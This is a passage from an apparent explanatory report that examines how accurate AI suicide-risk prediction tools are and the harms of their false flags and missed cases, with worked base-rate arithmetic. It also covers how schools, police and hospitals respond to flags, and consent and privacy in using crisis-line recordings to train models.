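The 82% sensitivity comes only from case-control studies, which tend to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The positive predictive values assume base rates of 0.7% for death by suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either. These outcomes are rarer in the general population, so the predictive values would be lower there. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. They conclude that the models are no better than older risk scales and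 too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks more encouraging. It combined 42 studies and found a sensitivity of 80% and an AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts. But some of these studies measured risk factors and outcomes at the same time, so they did not predict later attempts, and only five studies tested a model on outside data. Spittal and colleagues also excluded self-reported attempts. The cohort results in the table are therefore a better guide to how well models predict later self-harm and deaths.

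Health-record models have an advantage over voice models because records contain past attempts, diagnoses and hospital stays. A voice tool might detect recent changes missing from the records, but researchers would have to show this in people whose later outcomes are known.

### Repeated surveys by phone

Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, so a single assessment may miss them. *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), a news article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes a study by psychologist Matthew Nock and colleagues that tried to track these changes. They recruited more than 600 adults and adolescents who had recently received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care. Participants got up to six short surveys a day on their phones for three months, then one a day for another three months. The surveys asked about suicidal urges,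 intent and 17 moods, and the researchers measured how long people took to respond.

The team predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, and 87% of a broader group of events that included hospital stays to prevent an attempt. Agitation was a much stronger warning sign than depression. Each extra point of agitation on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt.

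Both headline figures are sensitivities, and the article gives no specificity or false-alarm rate. If 4 of 1,000 recently discharged patients attempted suicide in a given week, a system with 75% sensitivity would flag 3 of them. At 95% specificity, it would also flag about 50 other patients, and about 6% of its flags would be right. At 80% specificity, it would flag about 200 others, and only 1.5% of its flags would be right. A hospital should find out the system's approximate specificity before planning around the 75% figure.

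The study also had a live alert system for participants who reported high suicidal intent, so help may have changed its outcomes too. The surveys asked people directly about suicide, so the results do not show that suicidal thoughts someone hides can be detected from their voice. Harvard FAS mentions voice among the signals Nock's group is exploring in related work.

### From accuracy to false alarms

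Anyone who knows a tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate can work out what share of its flags will be right. Suppose a tool screens N people and the base rate is p. Then N × p people have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. The other N × (1 − p) people do not have it, and the tool wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives Bayes' rule for a screening test:

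positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The voice tool for university students that Lyu and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.78, and counsellors confirmed suicidal ideation in 6.7% of the students screened. A university that used it on 10,000 similar students could expect these results:

| | Suicidal ideation | No suicidal ideation | Total |
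|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 490 | about 2,050 | about 2,540 |
| Not flagged | about 180 | about 7,280 | about 7,460 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

About 19% of the flags would be correct, compared with 78% in the study's evenly split sample. A flagged student would still be about three times as likely as the average student to have suicidal ideation. About 2.4% of unflagged students would have it.

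A shorter form of the same rule is easier to use when the base rate changes. It multiplies the odds before a flag by the positive likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. This ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 0.73 / 0.22, or about 3.3, for the student tool. The students' odds of ideation before a flag are 670 to 9,330, or 0.072. Multiplying by 3.3 gives odds of 0.24, which is the same 19% probability.

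The result is far worse for deaths. If 1 in 10,000 people in the general population dies by suicide in a year, that is 100 deaths per million people. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would flag 73 of those 100 people and about 220,000 others, so about 1 flag in 3,000 would be right. Even this estimate assumes that the tool would predict deaths as accurately as it detects ideation. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.993% for half the flags to be right.

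The recordings of people who died within a year give a similar result. Krautz and colleagues report 76% accuracy. If that figure applied equally to people who died and people who didn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2, and about 1 flag in 3,200 would be correct in the general population.

Spittal and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for several groups. The table uses their one-year base rates and their results for a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best average they found for health-record models. The column for a ratio of 3.3 shows what the student tool would achieve if it were equally accurate in these groups.

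| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Flags right, ratio of 3.3 | Flags right, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Death by suicide after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Death by suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 6% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 19% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 39% | 66% |

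Using a tool on people treated for self-harm instead of the general population lowers the share of alarms that are false much more than tripling the tool's likelihood ratio does. Buyers should therefore consider where a tool will be used before comparing small differences in accuracy between models.

### Choosing a threshold

The 0.73 and 0.78 apply to one threshold, and a university could choose another. In the table below, the middle row applies the published sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 students. The first and last rows show roughly what a lower or higher threshold would do for the same number. They assume that the scores of students with and without ideation follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the AUC of 0.813 that Lyu and colleagues report.

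| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 50% | 600 | 4,670 | 11% |
| As published | 73% | 78% | 490 | 2,050 | 19% |
| High | 35% | 95% | 230 | 470 | 33% |

With the high threshold, the tool raises about 700 flags instead of 2,540, and a third of those 700 are correct. But it misses about 440 of the 670 students with ideation. Spittal and colleagues describe the same trade-off for health records, where developers often flag only the top 5% of patients. This keeps the number of flags manageable but usually misses more cases than it catches.

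Changing a language model's instructions can have the same effect as moving a threshold. In the second Beijing study, GPT-4 without examples correctly flagged 9 of the 20 callers who later showed suicidal behaviour and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 26. With six examples, it correctly flagged 18 and wrongly flagged 10. The version with examples had a higher F1 score (75% compared with 60%), but a hotline that could offer extra help to only a few callers might prefer the version without them. A developer who changes the instructions or the model after testing should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity again.

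The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A service can first decide how many unnecessary interviews it would accept to find one more student with ideation. If the answer is nine, it should flag students whose probability of ideation is at least 1 in 10. A lower threshold may be reasonable if a flag only leads to a friendly message offering support, but the threshold should be much higher if a flag could lead to a police visit, because a wrong flag can then do serious harm. The service should set the threshold before the final test to avoid data leakage.

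### Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold of 1 in 10 only makes sense if the tool's probabilities are accurate. Models trained on balanced samples usually give probabilities that are far too high for real use. If half the training group had suicidal ideation, a student who scores 50% is at average risk. At a university where 6.7% of students have ideation, the correct probability for that student is 6.7%.

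To correct for this, a developer can convert each probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the real odds to the odds in the training data. For a model trained on equal groups, that ratio is 0.072 / 1. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.072 gives odds of 0.29, or a probability of 22%. A score of 95% becomes 58%. If the service skipped this step and flagged everyone who scored at least 10%, it would flag students whose real probability was less than 1%.

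The correction is reliable only if nothing but the base rate has changed. Different phones, questions or age groups can also shift the scores, so the service still needs to check them against later attempts and deaths. It can group people by predicted probability and count how many in each group later attempt suicide or die by it.

Checking predictions of rare outcomes takes a very large number of people. Among 500 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, five attempts would be expected, but anything from one to ten would be compatible with a correct prediction. To check predictions of deaths in the general population, even a large university would have to combine its data with that of others over many years. Effective help makes checking harder because it reduces attempts among the people with the highest predicted risk, so a tool can seem to overestimate risk even when its warnings were right.

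Good calibration is not enough to make a tool useful. A tool that gave every student a probability of 6.7% would be perfectly calibrated on average but could not separate students at higher risk from those at lower risk. A buyer needs both calibration and AUC, measured in the group that will use the tool.

### Screening the same people again

Developers often suggest recording people every week or every day because suicidal thoughts change, but each round of screening produces more false alarms. If the university used the student tool every week, it would get about 2,050 false alarms each time, or more than 60,000 over a 30-week academic year.

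The number of different students affected depends on whether the errors repeat. If each week's errors were independent, a student without ideation would have a 92% chance of at least one wrong flag in ten weeks, since the chance of having none is 0.78^10, or about 0.08. If the errors came entirely from something lasting in students' voices, such as a naturally unsteady pitch, the tool would flag the same 22% every week. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from a study like Lyu and colleagues', which took one set of recordings from each student.

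If the voice tool's errors were independent from one recording to the next, requiring two flags before anyone acts would raise specificity to 95% and the share of flags that are correct to 44%, but lower sensitivity to 53%. If the same students were wrongly flagged each time, a second recording would not reduce false alarms. A different kind of second step, such as a short conversation with a counsellor, is less likely to repeat the tool's mistakes.

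A shorter period also means a lower base rate. Spittal and colleagues cite research in which 6.5% of patients harmed themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric ward, and 2.1% did so in the first four weeks. If a flag had a likelihood ratio of 10, about 41% of flags would be correct over the year and 18% over the four weeks. But about a third of the year's risk falls in those four weeks, so a service with limited staff could reasonably concentrate its checks there.

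### Where modest accuracy can still help

The case for using an imperfect tool is strongest in groups where attempts are common. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report, and electronic health records* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied patients after a visit to an emergency department. The best one-month model had an AUC of only 0.77, but 30.7% of the quarter of patients with the highest scores attempted suicide within a month, and that quarter accounted for 64.8% of all attempts.

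Those percentages imply that about 118 of every 1,000 patients attempted suicide within the month. The 250 with the highest scores would include 77 of them. The model's likelihood ratio was about 3.3, the same as the student tool's. Its flags were right far more often than flags for attempts in the general population would be, but only because the base rate was so high. Of the other 750 patients, 41, or about 5.5%, would attempt suicide within a month, so a low score would be a poor reason to send someone home without care.

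Flagging people can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong, if the response is cheap and safe. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the selection tool had a sensitivity of at least 17% and a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the required sensitivity was 36%. Average results for health-record models exceed both.

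Spittal and colleagues reply that such a tool would still leave out most of the people who later harm themselves, many of whom could have benefited. They recommend a proper assessment and effective aftercare for everyone treated in hospital for self-harm, whatever their predicted risk. This is a strong objection to using a score to ration care. It has less force if everyone already gets that care and a flag only adds something, such as an earlier phone call, provided staff have time for it.

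A voice tool would also have to improve on predictions from patients' answers and health records. In the emergency department study, patients' answers alone gave an AUC of 0.76 for attempts within a month, and 20 questions combined with a score from health records gave 0.77, as good as the best model. That leaves little for a recording to add on average, though it might still help with patients whom the answers miss. If a hospital with the same attempt rate recorded 1,000 patients, about 41 of those with lower scores would attempt suicide within a month. That would be enough for a first estimate of whether their voices differed from those of the other 709 patients with lower scores.

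## Weighing the harm of wrong flags and missed cases

The harm from a wrong flag depends mostly on how people respond to it. A friendly call from a counsellor may take ten minutes of a student's time, but the harm can be much greater if police take the student to hospital. No service seems to have published what happened when it acted on live flags from a voice or image tool for suicide risk. The evidence below therefore comes from models that use health records, software that scans students' writing, and research on psychiatric care in general.

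### A call from a clinician

Since 2017, the US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme has used a health-record model to flag the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility. Clinicians then review these patients' care and contact them. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared 40,816 flagged patients with patients who would have been flagged before the programme began. It also used patients with slightly lower scores to adjust for other changes between the two periods.

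The share of patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 2 percentage points more than expected, or by 5 points after adjustment for age and sex. The smaller figure is safer to rely on, because the flagged groups barely differed in age or sex and it is odd that adjusting for them more than doubled the effect. Psychiatric admissions fell by about 8 per 100 patients. Deaths by suicide did not clearly change. Within six months, 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of similar patients before the programme. About 93% of the patients were men, so the results provide little evidence about women.

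Contacting patients does not always help, though. *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, a 2022 trial by Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, randomised 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. One group got usual care, and the others were also offered either care management or a short online course in coping skills. Offering care management did not reduce self-harm, and patients offered the course harmed themselves more often than those with usual care. Under a broader definition of self-harm, neither offer made a statistically clear difference.

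Risk was highest among patients who started a programme and stopped within three months, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*. People who are getting worse may be more likely to drop out, so this does not show that stopping caused the harm. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk". That is reasonable, but the trial undermines the assumption that a low-cost offer of help is always harmless.

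The evidence on treatment is also discouraging for young people, whom many voice researchers hope to reach. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis, found no significant effect of treatment on suicidal ideation, attempts or deaths.

### A notice to parents or a school

Thousands of US school districts use monitoring software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert. Its use shows how schools respond to flags, but most of it analyses what students type rather than their voices or faces, so its error rates do not apply to voice tools.

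Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts of all kinds in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. Homework set off more than 200 of the false alarms, and one student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Vancouver, Washington, the software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide. Many of the district's alerts were serious, and many others were false alarms (Fortune, 2025). At a school in Missouri, an administrator arrived one morning to find 26 alerts about students who were researching suicide for a class (Reason, 2024).

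Schools also report benefits. In Seguin, Texas, an alert led a crisis team to approach a student with suicidal thoughts and give the parents resources, according to The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022). Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Gaggle, a company that monitors students' writing for schools, told Education Week (2021) that it had saved 1,408 lives in a year. It based that figure on reports from school districts and on flagged writing that contained a clear suicide plan. But about 5% of US adolescents report making a plan in a given year, and very few of them die by suicide, so most of the students Gaggle counted would probably have survived without an alert.

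Benefits also depend on whether anyone is free to respond to alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a report on these systems for the research organisation RAND, told the Associated Press that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors, as Newsday reports.

Telling parents about an alert can put some students in danger. Gaggle used to flag the words "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender", according to a news article on Gaggle's website. An alert about a message containing one of these words could reveal a student's sexuality to a hostile family. A student distressed by abuse at home could also be in more danger if the school calls the abuser.

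### A police visit

Police sometimes respond to these alerts. According to Reason, a 16-year-old girl and her family told the *New York Times* that officers woke them in the middle of the night because software had flagged a poem she had written. EFF, a digital rights group, says RAND found that schools without enough mental health staff often refer alerts to officers who aren't trained to handle young people's crises.

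Cancelling an alert may not stop the response. In October 2025, software that searches camera footage for guns flagged a teenager with a bag of crisps outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Four students say in a lawsuit that police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed them, although the original alert had already been cancelled (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The vendor's staff review alerts before passing them to schools. A camera tool for suicide risk would need the same chain of people to pass on a correction in time.

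Police officers may reach someone in immediate danger faster than anyone else could. There do not seem to be any figures on how often police visits prompted by automated flags prevent a suicide attempt or make a crisis worse.

### Detention in hospital

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to Lurye. These counts do not show how many of the 72 students were in danger.

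*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines how detention affects patients whom some doctors would detain and others would not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can hold someone for up to five days if mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. The study covers 16,630 first evaluations of adults aged 18 to 64 from 2014 to 2023. Doctors detained 78% of these people.

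Detained patients are usually more ill than released ones, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on the largely chance assignment of patients to doctors. Patients mostly see whichever doctor is free next, and some doctors detain far more people than others. Doctors near the lenient end of the range detained 64% of patients, and those near the strict end detained 93%.

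Suppose a strict and a lenient doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor detains 290 more of them. If three more of the strict doctor's patients then die, the method attributes those three deaths to the 290 extra detentions, an increase of about 1 percentage point per detention. The full analysis used 424 doctors and compared patients who came to the same hospital at similar times. It gave these estimates for borderline patients, whom some doctors would detain and others would release:

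| Within three months of evaluation | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Detention also reduced earnings in the next quarter by $1,128, or about 19%. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, it raised shelter use the following month by 1.5 percentage points. The researchers found no clear increase in outpatient care or medication use that might have offset these losses.

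The writer Freddie deBoer disputes the findings in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He points out that 48% of detained patients had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of released patients. This difference would make a direct comparison unreliable, but the researchers compared the patients of stricter and more lenient doctors, and those patients' recorded characteristics did not clearly differ. Two of his other objections are stronger. Strict doctors may also talk to patients differently or refer them elsewhere, and no test can fully rule out that this affected the results. Deaths are also rare, so the true increase could be well below or above 1 percentage point.

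The estimates apply only to borderline patients, about 43% of those evaluated, and not to people so clearly in danger that every doctor would detain them. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* adds that the results do not cover children, people aged 65 or over, repeat evaluations or voluntary stays. Allegheny County also detains an unusually large share of patients, so borderline patients in a county that detains a smaller share may be more ill and have more to gain from being detained. Welle told MindSite News that the study is not a reason to abolish involuntary holds (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*).

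None of these patients came to hospital because of an AI flag, but the study is relevant to such tools because a high score is most likely to change a doctor's decision in borderline cases, where the study found harm. If its estimate is right, every 100 extra detentions of borderline patients would lead to about one more death by suicide or overdose within three months. Doctors would presumably release many people flagged by mistake who had no suicidal thoughts, but 46 of the study's 424 doctors detained everyone they evaluated.

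Other research suggests that hospital helps some people. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a study of US veterans in which admission was associated with fewer later attempts among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day. Admission made no clear difference for patients who had only suicidal ideation or whose attempt was two to seven days earlier. A voice tool trained to detect ideation would mostly flag people for whom admission had no clear benefit. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that among 500 patients in Virginia, longer detention before a court hearing was associated with fewer later hospitalisations, which may not mean fewer attempts.

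The weeks after discharge are dangerous, whether or not detention is the cause. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed 72,275 patients in Sweden and found that their suicide rate in the first month after discharge was about four times their average rate over five years. These patients were severely ill, so the study can't show what would have happened without detention. *Beyond risk* suggests that the sudden loss of structure and delays in outpatient care may also contribute.

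### Avoiding help, lasting records and lost income

Fear of involuntary hospitalisation is already a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts, and automated scoring could increase that fear. A school counsellor in Vancouver told the Associated Press that the monitoring software Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm risks, but that students look for workarounds once it has caught them, according to techyes' *Schools are using AI to monitor students on provided laptops*.

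People who don't want software to score their voices can say less on a crisis line, hang up or never call. Nobody seems to have measured how many would do this if they knew a line used such a tool. Even a small effect could cancel out the benefit. Suppose a line has 10,000 callers a year and the tool helps staff recognise 50 more callers at high risk. If 1% of callers stay away, the line loses 100 people, and those who most fear detention may be the most likely to stay away. A crisis line could measure the effect by announcing the tool in some regions before others and comparing the number of calls.

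An involuntary commitment can also leave a lasting record, and in the United States it can bar someone from buying a firearm. A flag alone has no such legal effect, but the data behind it can be kept. Gaggle saved a screenshot of what set off each alert, and Fortune reports that officials in Vancouver accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots that anyone could open without a password. A clinician who finds an old flag in someone's notes may not know that a counsellor dismissed it the same day.

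Detained people can lose their jobs because many employers treat an unexplained absence of several days as resignation. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant loss of earnings among people held for five days or less, so the loss seems to come mainly from longer stays. There is little evidence on whether a flag alone affects hiring, promotion or insurance. The risk is probably highest when an employer or insurer pays for the tool and can find out who was flagged.

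### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Developers can reply that a wrong flag usually leads only to a question about suicide, and that asking is safe. There is good evidence that asking is safe. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* cites meta-analyses in which asking people about suicide did not appear to induce suicidal thoughts. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues, in which students who had been asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal ideation than those who had not. High-risk students were less distressed if they had been asked. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* also concludes that talking about suicide often reduces distress.

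But these studies tested the effect of asking questions, and a flag also gives people information about themselves. Someone told that software has detected suicide risk in their voice may feel watched or wonder if it detected something they haven't noticed. They also can't check how it reached that result. The studies therefore support a private conversation with a trained person after a flag, but not a letter to parents or a police visit.

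Researchers could test the effect of the flag itself by giving all flagged students the same conversation with a counsellor and randomly choosing which students learn that software prompted it. The evidence that asking about suicide is safe also weakens the case for these tools. If a direct question does no harm, a school or clinic could ask everyone.

### Missed cases and false reassurance

A missed case does harm if the tool leads someone to do less than they would have done without it. The student voice tool that Lyu and colleagues tested would miss about 180 of the 670 students with suicidal ideation in a university of 10,000. If the university had no screening before, those 180 would be no worse off. But if the tool replaced a questionnaire that would have found 100 of them, those 100 would lose their chance of help.

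Models that flag very few people miss nearly everyone who dies by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (2025) found that the programme's model missed 98.1% of the veterans who died by suicide, mainly because it flags only the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. That is about 6,800 patients a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A miss rate this high may be acceptable in a programme that adds extra care for those it flags, but it would be dangerous if clinicians took the absence of a flag to mean that a patient was safe.

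Clinicians' ratings have the same problem. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a UK inquiry into suicides among mental health patients, which found that staff had rated most of those who died as "low risk" at their last contact.

Most suicides can occur among patients rated low risk, even when the ratings are informative. Suppose staff rate 9,500 patients as low risk and 500 as high risk, and that 0.1% of the first group and 1% of the second die by suicide. The high-risk patients are ten times as likely to die by suicide, but about 10 of the 15 deaths are in the low-risk group because it is much larger.

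A low voice score can quickly go out of date. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes that suicidal thoughts can change rapidly, so a morning recording may not reflect a person's risk that evening. It is unknown whether clinicians ask fewer questions after seeing a low score. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians the same recorded interviews with and without a score.

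### Unequal errors

A single threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups. The REACH VET model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths among all patients but 82.4% among veterans involved with the criminal legal system. The suicide rate among these veterans is about 150 per 100,000 a year, compared with about 40 for other patients. Together with the model's positive predictive values (0.10% for these veterans and 0.05% overall), these figures imply that it flags about 2% of these veterans in a given month, compared with 0.1% of all patients. These veterans are therefore more likely to get help, but also far more likely to be flagged without later dying by suicide.

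Voice tools could make different errors for men and women because some voice features seem to change in opposite directions in men and women at high risk. Training data can add to the problem, as in the SpeechWellness Challenge, where girls made up a larger share of the at-risk group than of the comparison group. A model that partly detects sex instead of risk would wrongly flag more girls and miss more boys, although men and boys die by suicide more often in most countries. Much recent voice research has involved adolescents and students, so there is little evidence on errors among older people, whose voices are often rougher and less steady.

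Language and accent could matter just as much, because most voice studies have involved English speakers. An unfamiliar accent can also cause transcription mistakes, and a language model would then analyze words the person never said. Published error rates by accent do not seem to exist for suicide risk tools.

Evidence on disability is also missing, although there are obvious reasons to expect errors. A stammer adds hesitations, Parkinson's disease can flatten both voice and face, and many autistic people avoid eye contact. Developers have treated hesitation, flatness and avoided eye contact as possible signs of suicide risk. A tool may also miss distress in someone whose voice or expression never changes much.

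Error rates by skin colour seem to be unpublished too. The public-camera software that Naimi and colleagues tested often missed people because it lost track of them. If tracking fails more often for people with darker skin in poor light, such a tool would miss them more often.

Most studies include too few people to check a tool's sensitivity in a single group. If sensitivity is about 75%, researchers need around 70 people at risk in each group to measure it to within 10 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues had 48 students with suicidal ideation in total.

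Even equal error rates can lead to unequal harm if responses to flags differ between groups. In a survey of psychiatric inpatients in Norway, 12% of those born in Norway said they had been admitted against their will, compared with 43% of those born in Africa, according to *Patient-reported experience measures (PREMs), coercion, and mental health outcomes*. In Allegheny County, Black people made up 28% of evaluations for involuntary hospitalisation but 13.5% of the population. Neither comparison accounts for differences in illness, so neither shows how much of the gap is due to discrimination. A service that compares only its tool's error rates would miss such a gap, so it should also record how many flags for each group end in a phone call, a police visit or detention.

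## Asking for consent and protecting the recordings

A service that mishandles recordings can also harm people its tool never flags. A caller may talk for an hour about illness, debts and abuse, and nobody can take the recording back once it has leaked.

### Why voices and faces are hard to make anonymous

Deleting the name from a voice recording protects a patient's identity less than deleting it from a blood test, because friends can still recognise the voice and software can match it with other recordings, such as videos on social media. Face video has the same problem, and blurring the eyes and mouth would hide the parts the tool measures. If recordings leak, patients cannot change their voice or face as they could change a password.

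The recordings also reveal information about the speaker's health. A recording's presence in a collection of crisis calls shows that the speaker sought help, even before any model has scored it. A score adds a claim about the speaker's mental state, which can do harm whether or not it is correct.

Callers talk about parents, partners and friends who never consented, and posted photographs often show several people. Su and colleagues could remove the counsellor's voice from their hotline calls because the hotline recorded each side separately, but it is much harder to remove what callers say about their relatives.

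Following people up makes anonymity even harder. The Beijing hotline could link later suicide attempts to its recordings only if someone knew which phone number belonged to which call. A service can pseudonymise the recordings by replacing phone numbers with codes and locking away the key that matches them. This makes misuse harder, but the recordings are not anonymous as long as someone can reconnect them to the callers.

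Publishing research can also expose callers. To show which parts of a call their model weighted most heavily, Song and colleagues printed translated summaries of passages from four calls. The summaries contain no names, but one mentions a break-up, and a former partner who read it might recognise the caller.

### Four separate agreements

People can agree to care, to recording, to model training and to automated scoring, and agreeing to one does not imply agreeing to the others. Someone who phones a hotline to talk to a counsellor may accept a recording so that a supervisor can check the counsellor's work, but not want a company to train a model on it. Training mainly benefits other people, and its effects last long after the call. Scoring affects the caller directly, because a flag could lead to a phone call, a police visit or detention.

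The table compares how three real arrangements handle these agreements.

| | Care | Recording or collection | Model training | Automated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on a Chinese hotline | Caller chose to phone | Caller heard a notice | Notice mentioned only anonymised analysis | Not mentioned |
| Signed study consent | Usually separate from the study | Participant agrees in advance | Covered if the form describes it | Covered for research only |
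| Reuse of posted pictures | None | Person posted them for other reasons | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |

Callers to the hotline that Su and colleagues studied heard an automated message before they reached an operator. It said that the hotline would record the call, keep the data confidential and analyse it in anonymised form. The message gave reasonable notice of the recording, but hearing it is weak consent to model training. The paper does not report that the message mentioned AI or that callers could refuse the recording and still get help. The youngest callers were 12. The calls date from January 2022 to March 2023, but the ethics approval number suggests that the university approved the study in 2024, so the study was probably not planned when most of these people called.

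The word "anonymised" can also suggest more privacy than callers got. Two raters listened to each call to judge the risk, and a researcher listened again to the passages about suicide. They had good reasons to listen, but a clearer notice would state that researchers may hear the call.

Callers cannot give specific consent to analysis by software that does not exist when they are recorded. Song and colleagues used calls from 2015 to 2017 and processed them with Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. An ethics board can approve such reuse if it judges the research acceptable without specific consent, but its approval does not replace the callers' agreement.

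A signed study consent can inform participants much better, because researchers have time to explain what they will record, who will hear it, how long they will keep it and how to withdraw. The form should have separate boxes for the study itself, for sharing the data with other researchers and for commercial use. A participant who signs up for a study of voice and mood has not agreed to let a company put the resulting model in a school. Even good consent covers only the person who signs. The Facebook users in the study by Badian and colleagues agreed to share a year of activity, which included pictures of friends who had not agreed.

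The weakest arrangement is to reuse posted pictures or recordings without asking, as in the studies by Rashed and colleagues and Krautz and colleagues of people who died by suicide. The dead cannot agree or object, and few people who post a portrait expect anyone to use it to predict suicide. Researchers can still reduce the harm by consulting bereaved families, keeping the files private and publishing only group results.

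### Whether a person in crisis or a child can freely agree

People in crisis can still make decisions, so a service should not treat every caller as incapable. But it is hard to consent freely when getting help depends on saying yes. Some of the high-risk callers in the study by Su and colleagues were preparing to act within 72 hours. Someone in that state is unlikely to consider a data policy carefully and may agree to anything to reach a counsellor.

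It is better for a crisis line to provide care first and ask later for permission to train AI on the call. It could exclude every call from its training data by default, then send the caller a short message a few days later to ask. Emergency medicine researchers sometimes use a similar method, called deferred consent. The message must not reveal the call to anyone else who uses the phone, so the crisis line should first ask callers whether it is safe to contact them.

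Asking for consent later can reduce accuracy because some callers will refuse or not reply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 callers are at high risk. If 30% of them and 60% of the other callers agree, the training data will contain 30 high-risk callers and 540 others. The high-risk share falls from 10% to about 5%, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. Researchers can report how many people refused or did not reply, but they should still ask for consent despite this loss.

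Consent is harder to handle for children, because asking a parent can reveal the distress that the child called about. For a school study, researchers can ask both parents and children before recording anyone, and let a child refuse even if the parents agree. A helpline can't ask parents first without deterring some children from calling. It should be able to help a child in confidence, but that doesn't justify using the child's call to train a model. The safest default is to leave children's calls out of training unless an ethics board has approved a specific study with strong protections.

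In *Digital omnibus*, the consultancy TechGDPR describes proposals from Germany's data protection authorities that make a similar distinction. The authorities want children to have clearer rights to private counselling, but would limit children's ability to consent to the use of health data and bar them from consenting to automated decisions.

### The Crisis Text Line and Loris dispute

A 2022 dispute over text messages shows what can happen when an organisation treats one agreement as covering everything. Crisis Text Line is a US non-profit that offers support by text. According to *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* by Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, its website promised researchers in 2016 that there would be "no commercial use. Never ever ever." That promise had disappeared by late July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company run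 by the same person as Crisis Text Line, was set up that November and in January 2018 received a licence to use de-identified conversations.

Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service staff understand the feelings of the people they are chatting with, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The arrangement was public, but few texters would have known about it until Politico published Levine's *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions* in January 2022. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete what it had received. The charity announced this in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) and said that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020.

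Crisis Text Line had argued that the data no longer identified anyone. The privacy group EPIC (2022) replied that commercial use of such conversations crosses an ethical line, no matter how carefully they are de-identified. Both points can be true, because de-identification lowers the risk of exposure but does not show that texters agreed to help build customer service software. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks whether people would have kept texting if the first reply had told them about the data sharing.

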